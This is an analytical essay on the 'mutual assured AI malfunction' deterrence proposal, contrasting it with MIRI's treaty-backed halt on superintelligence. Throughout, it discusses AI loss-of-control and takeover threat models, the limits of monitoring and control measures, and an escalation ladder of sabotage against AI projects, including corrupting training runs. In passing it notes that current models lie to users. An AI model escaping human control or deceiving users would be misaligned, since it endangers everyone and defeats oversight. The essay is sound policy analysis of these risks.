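# Why mutual assured AI malfunction treats a rival's controlled superintelligence as a threat

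## What mutual assured AI malfunction proposes

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for how states competing to build advanced artificial intelligence could deter each other from seeking sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any such project before it succeeded, which should discourage it from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published on 7 March and revised on 14 April. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers.

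*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with efforts to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to strengthen the US chip industry and the US military's use of AI. MAIM covers only what great powers, chiefly the United States and China, do to one another.

*AI Safety Newsletter #49*, published by Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, summarises the argument. A state that builds superintelligence either loses control of it, which endangers every country, or keeps control, which endangers its rivals. The rivals therefore have a reason to threaten sabotage in both cases. The claim that a controlled system endangers rivals is the more surprising of the two and the one in dispute.

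### The strategies it competes with

Hendrycks and colleagues contrast MAIM with three existing approaches. One is a hands-off strategy, in which governments place no restrictions on AI developers, their models or chip sales. They object that AI which speeds up research can also help terrorists engineer bioweapons or hack infrastructure, and that threats of sabotage will not deter terrorist groups as they might deter states.

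Under a voluntary moratorium, developers or governments would choose to stop development. MAIM's proponents object that governments see AI as a route to military dominance, and that rivals have little reason to trust a promise to stop if they cannot check it. But MAIM has more in common with a moratorium than this criticism suggests. It would also hold states back from the most dangerous kind of development, but would back that limit with force.

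The authors object most pointedly to the monopoly strategy, in which the United States would run a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and reach superintelligence first. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a podcast interview by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, Hendrycks said the aim was that the Americans "get to tell all the other countries what to do." He thought the plan assumed a lead over China that the United States no longer had. He also thought it could not be kept secret, since satellites would spot an enormous data centre in the desert and people would notice several hundred top researchers going missing. Hendrycks added a practical difficulty in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), his post announcing the paper on the forum LessWrong. Many researchers at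 American laboratories have family in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. In his view, rivals would see the project coming and destroy it.

### The escalation ladder

The means of sabotage escalate from quiet measures to open war. Espionage comes first, because a state has to know what its rival is building before it can decide whether to interfere. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that China could see most of what goes on inside four leading American AI companies by exploiting an undiscovered flaw in Slack, the messaging service their staff use.

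Covert sabotage comes next. An attacker might degrade a training run, the long computation that produces a model, or corrupt the model itself, leaving the developer unsure whether an enemy or a bug was to blame. A state that wants its rival to know about the attack can move on to an overt cyberattack, for instance by disabling the power plant that supplies a data centre. The next step is a physical strike on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible AI futures, treats MAIM as one version of a wider "Threat of Sabotage" scenario and adds the destruction of chip supply chains to the possible attacks. The final step is to threaten things unrelated to AI.

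The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that would rather stop the development of advanced AI altogether, gives two reasons for escalating in steps in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A gradual start gives the target a chance to back down, and it lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja add that if talks have failed to settle what a state will tolerate, a small, early act of sabotage shows the rival that it has gone too far.

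Hendrycks does not expect states to need the upper rungs of the escalation ladder. He called strikes with conventional weapons "pretty needless" and wanted data centres far from cities, so that an attack on a power plant would not black out a population. He and Khoja think the lower rungs work because AI development is vulnerable. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a determined rival, and so does Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

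### Intelligence recursion

Mutual assured AI malfunction is meant above all to deter an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja define as "fully autonomous AI research and development." It does not call for states to attack every AI project. Developers now use AI to help human researchers, but in a recursion the AIs would do the research themselves. Many copies of one model would design its successor, copies of the successor would design the next model, and humans would have little part in the process.

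In the podcast interview, Hendrycks guessed that OpenAI had about 200 researchers. He suggested that an AI as good at research as the best of them could run as 100,000 copies, each working around the clock at 100 times human speed. Taken literally, that is the labour of ten million researchers. The figure leaves out the time experiments spend waiting for computing power, so it is better read as an illustration of the mechanism than as an estimate. Still, the mechanism explains why a lead of a few months might matter so much. A country slightly ahead of its rival could start a recursion and pull far away before the rival caught up.

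A recursion could also lead to either of the outcomes the authors fear. It could give one state an overwhelming advantage, or it could produce a system that nobody controls, because humans would be supervising so little of the work. A rival watching from outside would not know which to expect and would have reason to act before finding out.

Some alarming capabilities are much weaker triggers for sabotage. An AI with expert knowledge of viruses would be very dangerous in the hands of terrorists, but Hendrycks thinks it would give the great powers a reason to cooperate and little reason to sabotage each other. He expects them to sabotage a project that could suddenly upset the balance of power between them.

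Recursion has an advantage as a red line, the threshold that provokes a response, because it describes something a state does. "Artificial general intelligence" has many definitions, and Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat tied to it would not shape anyone's expectations. MIRI objects that the recursion line is hard to see in practice, because AI takes over research work gradually and a state can keep advancing without ever doing one thing that plainly crosses the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the step from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, whereas David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, fears days to weeks. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have almost no time to respond and would have to draw the line much earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines might be necessary, and they look to inspections to make them enforceable.

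### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under MAD, each side keeps enough weapons safe from a surprise attack to destroy the attacker afterwards. The threat is retaliation, which neither side has to carry out unless the other strikes first. Hendrycks told Frazier that he uses the acronym MAIM largely to "allude to" MAD and that the two differ in many ways.

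The most important difference between MAIM and MAD is timing. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAD rests on retaliation and MAIM on preemption, and they liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a project as soon as it sees an imminent threat there, even if the project's owner has harmed no one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that some of the critics' comparisons with MAD therefore fail. Nuclear deterrence needs a victim who can identify the attacker and hit back, but sabotage can wreck a project without anyone learning who did it, and the fear of losing the project may be deterrent enough.

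The penalty under MAD is the destruction of a country, while on most rungs of MAIM's ladder it is the failure of the forbidden project, which strategists call deterrence by denial. MIRI observes that the top rung, an attack on assets unrelated to AI, is deterrence by punishment, which it thinks carries a greater risk of escalation. MAD has lasted for generations, while Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify.

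Hendrycks and his colleagues have not always been so clear about timing. The abstract of their March 2025 paper refers to "preventive sabotage", but the conclusion refers to a "retaliatory response". In their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they write that a state grabbing for AI supremacy can expect "preemptive sabotage", and a few lines later that a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". The two descriptions are consistent only if the project itself is the offence. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this when they argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, so that sabotage is self-defence.

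MAIM is preemptive, so a state that builds superintelligence, keeps it under control and leaves its neighbours alone can still be a target. Its rivals act on what the system would allow it to do. If MAIM were retaliatory, that state would have nothing to fear.

### Forecast and recommendation

MAIM is both a prediction about what states will do and a policy for them to adopt. The prediction is that states can already sabotage one another's AI projects and will threaten to do so once they understand the stakes. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the default. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also reads their paper as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop their rivals from racing to superintelligence.

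The policy is to make this default less dangerous. States should tell each other in advance which activities they will not tolerate and how they would respond. They should build data centres away from cities, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that a rival sees the fortification itself as a threat. Each side should leave its AI projects open to the other's sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja describe this as a change from "unstructured preemption" to a steadier form of deterrence. In their essay, the name MAIM refers to the improved version, whereas in the paper's original summary it referred to the situation states are already in, or nearly in.

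That shift makes the proposal hard to interpret. Hendrycks said in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might be later and did not claim that China was thinking this way yet. MIRI asks why, if the incentive is so strong, nobody has seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. The wording also changed, from states that "may preventively sabotage" rival projects in the summary Hendrycks posted on LessWrong to states that may threaten to do so in the April revision. Hendrycks and his coauthors deny that they are advocating attacks, which is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Khoja's statement that disrupting a rival's recursion "would clearly be warranted." A commenter on the LessWrong post summed up the general complaint well by saying that the authors present things they want to happen as inevitable while also arguing that those things are a good idea.

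The two halves need different tests. If the forecast is right, the danger of sabotage comes from foreign governments' fears, and rewriting a policy document can't remove it. Any remedy, including proof of alignment, would have to change what those governments believe about their own safety.

### Obedience, general safety and peaceful aims

If a state proved that its superintelligence was aligned, in the narrow sense of the word, it would be showing that the AI reliably does what the state or company holding it wants. Hendrycks and colleagues mean this when they describe a state that succeeds in controlling its AI.

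An AI can be obedient without being generally safe, which means doing no serious harm to anyone, whoever gives the orders. If told to shut down another country's power grid, an obedient system would comply, while a generally safe one would refuse. Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish an AI agent's duties to the public from its duties to its principal, the person or body it acts for.

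A government may intend to use its AI system only for medicine and economic growth, but engineers who examined every part of the system would learn nothing about that intention, because the intention is the government's. The government might also change its mind or lose power, and the AI would obey its successor just as well. Hendrycks and Khoja have this kind of doubt in mind when they say that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use.

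*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists two separate motives for sabotage: fear that a rival will gain a strategic advantage and fear that it will build a misaligned AI. If a state could prove to its rivals that its superintelligence obeys it, that would address the second fear but not the first, so they could still have a reason to sabotage it. Hendrycks and his co-authors say in TIME that a Chinese project on the brink of superintelligence would threaten the United States whether or not Beijing could control it.

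## The case that a controlled superintelligence is itself a threat

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state's superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not the state keeps control of it. They write that "survival is threatened" if the state loses control, and also "if the rival state retains control and the AI is powerful."

### From danger to sabotage

At worst, losing control would kill everyone, an outcome the authors call "omnicide". Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a state's allies would have good reason to worry if it began an intelligence recursion, because an AI that nobody controlled would threaten them too.

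Keeping control of a superintelligence endangers fewer people than losing control of it. The owner is safe from its own AI and its friends may be as well, but its rivals face a government with an extremely powerful tool. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that, for those rivals, success would still "threaten their survival because then they could use it against them." He was talking about what the owner could do, whether or not it wanted to attack anyone. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter likewise claims only that a state in control of superintelligence "could undermine the security of its rivals."

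Hendrycks and colleagues make two more assumptions to get from danger to sabotage. They assume that states facing a threat of this size will act before the owner has turned the AI into a weapon, and that those states can do so because spies, hackers and missiles can all reach an AI project. They conclude that a state should expect sabotage if any rival believes the state's project poses an unacceptable risk. On this view, one frightened government is enough, even if it is wrong and all the others are calm, so an owner has to worry about what its rivals think as well as what its AI can do.

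A rival can follow this reasoning without knowing p, the probability of a loss of control. The harm it should expect is p times the harm of an uncontrolled superintelligence, plus (1 − p) times the harm of facing a state that controls one. Better safety engineering lowers p, which makes extinction less likely and domination more likely. Expected harm falls only because domination is the lesser harm, and it stays well above zero even when p is zero.

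Domination by a rival is a lesser harm than extinction, but how much lesser is hard to say, partly because *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "survival" for both. Extinction would kill everyone, while domination might end a country's independence or only bring down its government. Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney are more careful, writing that China's leaders would probably expect total American domination to be bad for China, or at least for Communist Party rule. Leaders might accept enormous risks to avoid losing power, but their citizens might not. The case for sabotage still works if domination is merely very bad, but a state should then accept less risk of war to prevent it.

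### Why the capability gap matters

The claim about a controlled system applies only if "the AI is powerful", and what counts as powerful depends on what rivals have. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a rival with a vastly more powerful AI would be a severe national security emergency, and that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities.

Adam Khoja made this point in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article. They had argued that superintelligence need not bring world domination, since the United States and China might stay close in capability. Khoja replied that this did not contradict the paper. He wrote that the danger to a state comes from the capability gap between nations, whatever absolute level either has reached. If both sides could be highly confident that the gap would stay small throughout development, they would have less incentive to attack each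 other.

Two states with equally capable, equally obedient superintelligences would have less reason to sabotage each other than a state would have to sabotage a rival with a large lead. The state fears its rival's lead, and control matters because it lets the rival's government use that lead.

Khoja worries that a recursion could turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. At an ordinary pace of research, that means missing six months of progress. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagines AI doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month." At a decade a year, an American recursion would produce five years' worth of progress in the six months before China could start its own. At a decade a month, it would produce sixty years' worth.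 These figures are generous to the leader, since they assume that the pace holds and that China learns nothing from the American work in the meantime. Still, they show how a six-month delay that is tolerable at an ordinary pace of research could be alarming during a recursion.

Hendrycks and Khoja also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." Company executives have reasons to promote their technology, so these quotations are weak evidence that a recursion would work this way. Hendrycks and Khoja use them to make the narrower point that governments cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

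This is why Khoja regards attempting a recursion as a "bid for dominance", though other kinds of AI development might not be. There may be hardly any gap between the two countries when the recursion starts, but a rival reacts to the gap it expects, and it would have to be very sure of its forecast to do nothing. A country's truthful assurance that the two are level today offers little comfort if it has just put many AIs to work designing their successors.

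Khoja counts stealing a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, as arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the rival's lead. Hendrycks and colleagues also place stolen weights among the covert acts on their escalation ladder. Theft makes sense against a rival that has a lead and controls its system, but if nobody could control the system, stealing it would be useless or worse, because there would then be two uncontrollable systems.

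The inspections suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* also concern capability. An AI could examine a rival's data centre and report only whether the facility was creating new destabilising models, keeping everything else secret. It would not have to report whether those models obeyed their owner.

### How control becomes power

Hendrycks and colleagues see superintelligence more as a way to speed up all military innovation than as a weapon in its own right. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise say that the ability to develop and field breakthroughs faster than anyone else matters more than any specific "superweapon". A country can try to build a defence against a particular missile, but it is much harder to prepare for a rival that might invent several new kinds of weapon in a year, none of which anyone has yet described.

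Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state with subnuclear dominance could win any conflict in which nuclear weapons were not used. They mention next-generation drones, which could give this advantage on the battlefield. The losing side would still have its nuclear arsenal as a last resort, although using it would probably mean its own destruction. A strategic monopoly removes that last resort, so its owner can attack or coerce rivals without fearing a nuclear reply.

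The difference between subnuclear dominance and a strategic monopoly matters for the claim that a controlled system threatens a state's survival. A state facing subnuclear dominance could lose territory or influence, and it might have to choose between giving way and starting a nuclear war, but its rival would still have a strong reason not to push it close to collapse. Only a strategic monopoly would give the rival complete control over whether the state survives.

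To gain a first-strike capability, a state would have to defeat its rival's second strike, the ability to hit back after a surprise nuclear attack. Countries protect that ability by hiding some missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that AI might expose submarines by making the oceans more transparent, and might locate mobile launchers. It might also help design a good missile defence system. He thinks either kind of breakthrough could be highly destabilising.

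These technologies would work best together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 200 nuclear warheads, a surprise attack destroys 90% of them, and the attacker's missile defence stops 90% of the rest. Two would get through. Finding hidden launchers would raise the share destroyed in the first strike, and better interceptors would raise the share stopped in flight. But two warheads could still destroy two cities, which would be enough to deter many leaders. To gain a strategic monopoly, the attacker would need both technologies to be almost perfect, and would need to believe that they were.

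Even a purely defensive system can look like a threat. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their missile defences, because a country with good defences might feel able to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues use this history to argue against fortifying AI projects, but it also applies to what a controlled superintelligence might design. Even if its owner sincerely asked only for protection, rivals would have reason to worry about the result.

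Cyberweapons might upset another balance. Hendrycks said that China could take down an American power grid without much difficulty, but that the United States would probably do the same in return. Both countries therefore hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja include "comprehensively destructive cyberweapons" among the possible superweapons. If one of these could cripple a country's infrastructure before it could respond, fear of retaliation would no longer restrain the attacker.

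Nobody knows whether any of this is possible, but Hendrycks puts the burden of proof on those who doubt the danger. He told Frazier that anyone who thinks superintelligence would not be destabilising has to bet that humans have already explored technology more or less to its limits and that extra intelligence would yield few breakthroughs. He doubts that people will accept that bet. His argument gives a rival good reason to be afraid, but it overlooks the possibility that superintelligence could produce many important inventions without producing the few that defeat nuclear deterrence. Whether a lead in AI would become dominance is a separate dispute.

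### One response to two dangers

*Superintelligence Strategy* includes a table of threats and responses that prescribes MAIM both for destabilising superweapons and for loss of control over a recursion. A developer who completely ruled out loss of control would therefore still face MAIM as a response to the threat of superweapons.

*Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates a similar point with a diagram of the possible outcomes of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. China may sabotage the project. If it doesn't, either country may take the lead, and the leader may or may not control the recursion that follows. An uncontrolled recursion leads to omnicide. After a controlled one, the leader may create a superweapon and crush the other country. If a controlled recursion produces no superweapon, the predicted result is escalation.

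*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scenario in which the United States outpaces China, escapes sabotage and keeps control of the recursion, but achieves neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing condemns the project as a severe escalation because Washington was trying to gain a strategic monopoly. The paper calls extreme escalation the "typical outcome" of such a project and omnicide the worst foreseeable one.

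This path extends the argument beyond the capability gap. The attempt to acquire a controlled superintelligence badly damages relations between the two countries, even though no large gap opens at any stage and the AI does what it is told. The tree contains no probabilities, so "typical" is the authors' judgement and the diagram does not establish it. The tree also has no ending in which one country acquires a controlled superintelligence and leaves the other in peace. People who favour seeking dominance would call that a serious omission, because it is the ending they hope for.

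### Assurances and acts of war

Hendrycks and Khoja in effect defend the omission when they say that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them, citing Russia's likely distrust of American assurances. They expect powerful states to view any rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. A government might not believe even a sincere assurance, for reasons that concern how states make promises and have little to do with AI.

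In their TIME article, Hendrycks and his co-authors say that Vladimir Putin has little chance of obtaining superintelligence first, but they still expect him, like Xi Jinping, to respond to an imminent American monopoly on power by threatening sabotage. A state with no hope of winning the race may even be the most dangerous one to alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models.

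Mutual assured AI malfunction applies the same reasoning to both sides. If China were on the verge of success, the strategy's proponents write in TIME, the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. The argument does not depend on the owner being a dictatorship or the threatened rival being a democracy. On this account, Beijing would want to stop an American project for the same reason an American might want Washington to stop a Chinese one.

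Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression" and that a bid for dominance can be an act of war. In their view, the bid for total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act. They see threatening to sabotage it as an effort to preserve some balance of power, which can be a proportionate response to a rival that might escape nuclear deterrence altogether.

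The idea was already in the original paper, where Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction in a diagram that pairs a bid for strategic dominance with a nuclear first strike.

Wildeford and Delaney observe that people now see training an AI as normal and legitimate, and launching missiles at data centres as unacceptable. For MAIM to hold, they say, large training runs or data centres would have to count as acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt as national security officials grasp the stakes. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

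Hendrycks and Khoja may be right about the norms and still have trouble justifying sabotage. An imminent threat usually means an attack about to happen, but they use the phrase for a capability that a rival is about to acquire and might never use. They also say that sabotage can be justified when a rival is "bidding for complete power", which sounds like a statement about the rival's aims. But outsiders cannot infer a government's aims from the recursion it runs. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim is quite plausible as a prediction of how a frightened government would defend an attack, but it does less to show that the attack would be right.

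### Loyal AI and the problem of alignment

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI to be loyal, which is in tension with their account of what rivals fear. Their domestic policy proposals would give each AI agent duties like those of a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, who must act faithfully for a client. This is a sensible safety measure, because an agent that pursued its own interests, or someone else's, would be dangerous to the person relying on it.

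A state has reason to fear a loyal AI controlled by a hostile government, because the AI will carry out that government's plans faithfully. A military AI that does exactly what its commanders want is a better weapon than an unreliable one, which might fail at a crucial moment. Progress in making AI obedient could therefore make a country's own citizens safer while giving its rivals more to fear.

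"Superintelligence Strategy" limits the loyalty of AI agents by also giving them a duty of reasonable care to the public and a duty not to lie. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he expects tort law, which allows injured people to sue for damages, to make companies watch their agents more carefully. These limits should work reasonably well when a customer asks an agent to harass a neighbour, but they would do little to protect China from an agent working for the Pentagon. Courts do not usually enforce a duty of care towards an enemy in war, and a foreign government would be unwise to rely on that changing.

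The paper's fiduciary rules are in tension with MAIM but don't outright contradict it, because the rules are for agents that people and businesses use, while MAIM is about states trying to dominate one another. A loyal system could also be generally safe, although its owner might then remove the safeguards. Still, the paper's safety and deterrence proposals protect different people. A well-behaved AI agent protects the person it works for and, to some extent, the public around that person, while rivals abroad rely for protection on their ability to sabotage the project.

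Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that researchers could remove the danger of losing control by solving alignment once and for all, because they see steering a recursion as a changing problem with no one-off solution. They think researchers can probably manage the technical problem of making current AIs follow instructions. In a recursion, however, methods that worked on a system humans had tested might fail on its successors. They think extensive monitoring and control measures can reduce the risk of losing control, but they don't claim that these measures can eliminate it.

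Hendrycks and colleagues also describe two ways to lose control without a recursion. A society can gradually hand more decisions to automated systems until it can't do without them, or somebody can release a harmful AI on purpose. A state could therefore keep control through a recursion and lose it years later. Its rival may then face domination by a foreign government first, and later the effects of that government losing control of its AI.

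The prospect of controlling a superintelligence also makes losing control of one more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that states will neglect caution in pursuit of a strategic monopoly, and they urge states to tolerate only an extremely low risk of catastrophe. Their example is Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, who set a tiny limit for the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that states racing for superintelligence might instead accept a chance of disaster above ten per cent. Without coordination, they say, a state's decision to start a recursion will depend on how likely it thinks it is to lose control. A state that became confident in its alignment methods would then have less reason to hold back, and rivals who learned of that confidence could reasonably expect a recursion to begin soon.

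## The case that the danger is losing control

Some people who want to stop superintelligence care little about which country builds it. They think nobody could control it, so whoever built it would probably kill everyone, including themselves. Like the proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), some of them accept military force as a way to prevent this. But because they fear losing control, proof of alignment matters much more to their argument than to the case for MAIM.

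### Yudkowsky's 2023 article

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, published the best-known version of this argument in TIME on 29 March 2023, two years before *Superintelligence Strategy*. An open letter had just asked laboratories to pause training for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Yudkowsky declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built an AI much smarter than humans under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He argued that such an AI could kill people without hating them if it had other goals and a use for the matter they are made of.

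He thought that making such a system safe could easily take thirty years, and that the first serious mistake would kill everyone before anyone could learn from it. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the largest computer clusters, track sales of the chips used to train AI, and keep lowering the limit on computing power for training as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

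Two days later Yudkowsky clarified his position, because some critics had accused him of proposing nuclear strikes. He meant that states should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear ones. He accepted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that attacking a country that had not signed would be extraordinary. He said he did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

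Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The strike shows that states sometimes use force to stop a technology before it exists. But it fits MAIM better than it fits his own argument, because Israel feared a bomb that Iraq would control and could choose to use, while Yudkowsky fears a machine that would kill the people who built it.

### A danger to the attacker and the target alike

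Hendrycks and colleagues describe a controlled superintelligence as a threat to its owner's rivals. Yudkowsky described superintelligence as a technology that "can have no true owner." In his view, if an American company built it, Americans would die along with everyone else. An American government that believed this would have as much reason to close a laboratory in California as to bomb one in China. A state that destroyed a rival's data centre on these grounds would be trying to protect the rival's population as well as its own.

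An alliance with the country that builds a superintelligence would not protect against a loss of control. Britain has much less to fear than Russia from a superintelligence that reliably obeys Washington, but the two countries would be in equal danger from one that obeyed nobody. Parity between rivals would not help either. A small capability gap makes controlled systems less threatening, but if two countries have equally advanced systems that they cannot control, either system could destroy them both.

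This common danger gives rivals a shared interest in stopping superintelligence, but they may still not agree to stop. If every government accepted Yudkowsky's forecast, none would build superintelligence and airstrikes would be unnecessary. Force matters when a government thinks the risk is small, or accepts the risk because it would keep most of the gains while the whole world shared the losses.

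Yudkowsky gave an example of such a disagreement, in which Britain, the United States and China come to believe that large training runs could kill everyone, and Russia builds a large cluster anyway. He argued that the three should be ready to destroy the cluster even if they were certain that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. They should also tell Russia this well in advance, so that it did not mistake the threat for a bluff. He added that they would need to be just as explicit if their belief about the danger were false. That is good advice for avoiding miscalculation, but the policy still depends on the forecast, because a coalition that was wrong could start a nuclear war to prevent a disaster that was never going to happen.

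### A treaty with force behind it

MIRI has since turned the idea into a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations (individual calculations). About 30 models had already used more than ten times that amount by 2025, so the limit would apply long before anyone came close to superintelligence, and much earlier than MAIM's main red line, an intelligence recursion.

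MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) describes superintelligence built anywhere as a threat to the national security of every state. Much like MAIM, it predicts that states which understand the danger may take military action on their own. MIRI hopes a treaty would make this unnecessary, but its draft would still let signatories carry out targeted cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if sanctions and other measures failed, or in an emergency. They would have to explain their reasons publicly and end the operations once the project stopped.

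Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have put a similar text on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under its Article XII, the right to self-defence in the United Nations Charter may justify attacking before a superintelligence exists. The article covers both signatories and outsiders. Signatories agree not to treat measured attacks that follow the rules as provocations or retaliate against them.

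A government that signed would be agreeing in advance to let other countries bomb its data centres if it cheated. It might accept this if it expected to be among the victims of its own project. A government that expected to control its superintelligence would have much less reason to sign.

The treaty would not bind countries that don't join it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website, notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. The world has so far survived those exceptions, but the drafters think even one superintelligence built by an outsider would be too dangerous to allow, so they would deny outsiders advanced AI chips as well as ask them to join.

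### What proof of alignment would change

A country watching a rival build superintelligence has to weigh two dangers, that the rival could lose control of it and that the rival could keep control of it. Someone who objects to superintelligence only because nobody could control it counts only the first danger. That danger shrinks as p, the probability of losing control, falls, and it disappears when p is zero.

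If losing control were the only danger, real proof that a superintelligence was aligned would remove the reason to strike, whether the owner was an ally or an enemy and however far ahead the owner was. A state that accepted the proof and still threatened to attack would need another justification, such as fear of what the owner might do with the system.

The proof would have to cover any successors the system designed, and it would apply only to the project it described. Yudkowsky also wants more than obedience, since he worries about building an AI that does not care about people or other conscious creatures. But if an obedient AI killed people on its owner's orders, the danger would come from the owner, and rivals would be back to the fear that MAIM describes.

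Yudkowsky and MIRI reply that no such proof is in sight. Yudkowsky accepts that humans could, in principle, create something much smarter than themselves and survive, but he thinks this would take scientific insights that nobody has yet. Scher and colleagues point out that an AI's goals emerge from training and are not written in by its developers. Developers still struggle to stop today's models from lying to their users.

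Some companies hope that AI itself will do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues allow that this might work if the companies were far more cautious than they are now, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. They think a government deciding what to do about a superintelligence project in the next few years should expect the resulting system to be uncontrolled.

That conclusion holds only if p is high. Scher and colleagues also address readers who think it is fairly low, arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry, among others, takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. This is a reasonable argument for halting but a poor one for ignoring controlled superintelligence. If the chance of extinction is 10%, there is a 90% chance of other outcomes, and in many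 of them somebody may well control an extremely powerful system. A government that believed the 10% figure would have to worry about both dangers.

### How MIRI treats a controlled superintelligence

MIRI's researchers also consider the case in which a rival controls its superintelligence. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, written for MIRI in April 2025, begins with Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes and then assesses MAIM largely on its own terms. Abecassis thought MAIM framed the strategic problem correctly, and he worked from its description of the stakes. His example of a decisive advantage was a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

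Abecassis argues that the possibility of dominance mainly makes deterrence harder. It gives a rival a reason to sabotage the project but also gives the owner a reason to continue, and he thinks sabotage would not do enough damage to stop a determined owner. He proposes drawing red lines much earlier, around advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. States would then stop advanced AI before anyone had a finished system whose alignment they could argue about.

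A month later, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI counted both a rival's strategic advantage and misaligned AI as motives for sabotage. They also imagined that the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek a decisive advantage over each other. The two countries might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it, so Barnett and Scher think that ending the rivalry would not solve the problem of control. Hendrycks and colleagues could also be right that controlling AI would leave the problem of rivalry unsolved.

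Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world of sabotage threats and low under a global halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and the low rating assumes that governments have already agreed to a halt, which is the hard part.

By November 2025, Scher and colleagues were openly describing the danger of a controlled system. They wrote that an aligned superintelligence might give its holder "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power", and that under current conditions as few as one to ten people might control it. They still thought misalignment was worse, arguing that humanity could probably survive wars and oppression made possible by AI but could not recover from an AI takeover.

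Their conditions for ending the halt also go beyond alignment. They suggest waiting until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. World leaders might also want to deal with concentrated power and geopolitical instability first.

The treaty's procedures could have the same effect. The United States and China would each be able to veto major changes, so China could block a return to development because it feared American dominance, even if it fully believed an American proof of alignment. A country would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving, and the other members could use that time to make sure it had no means of pursuing superintelligence. Even if countries signed the treaty because they feared losing control, they might keep it in force because they feared a rival.

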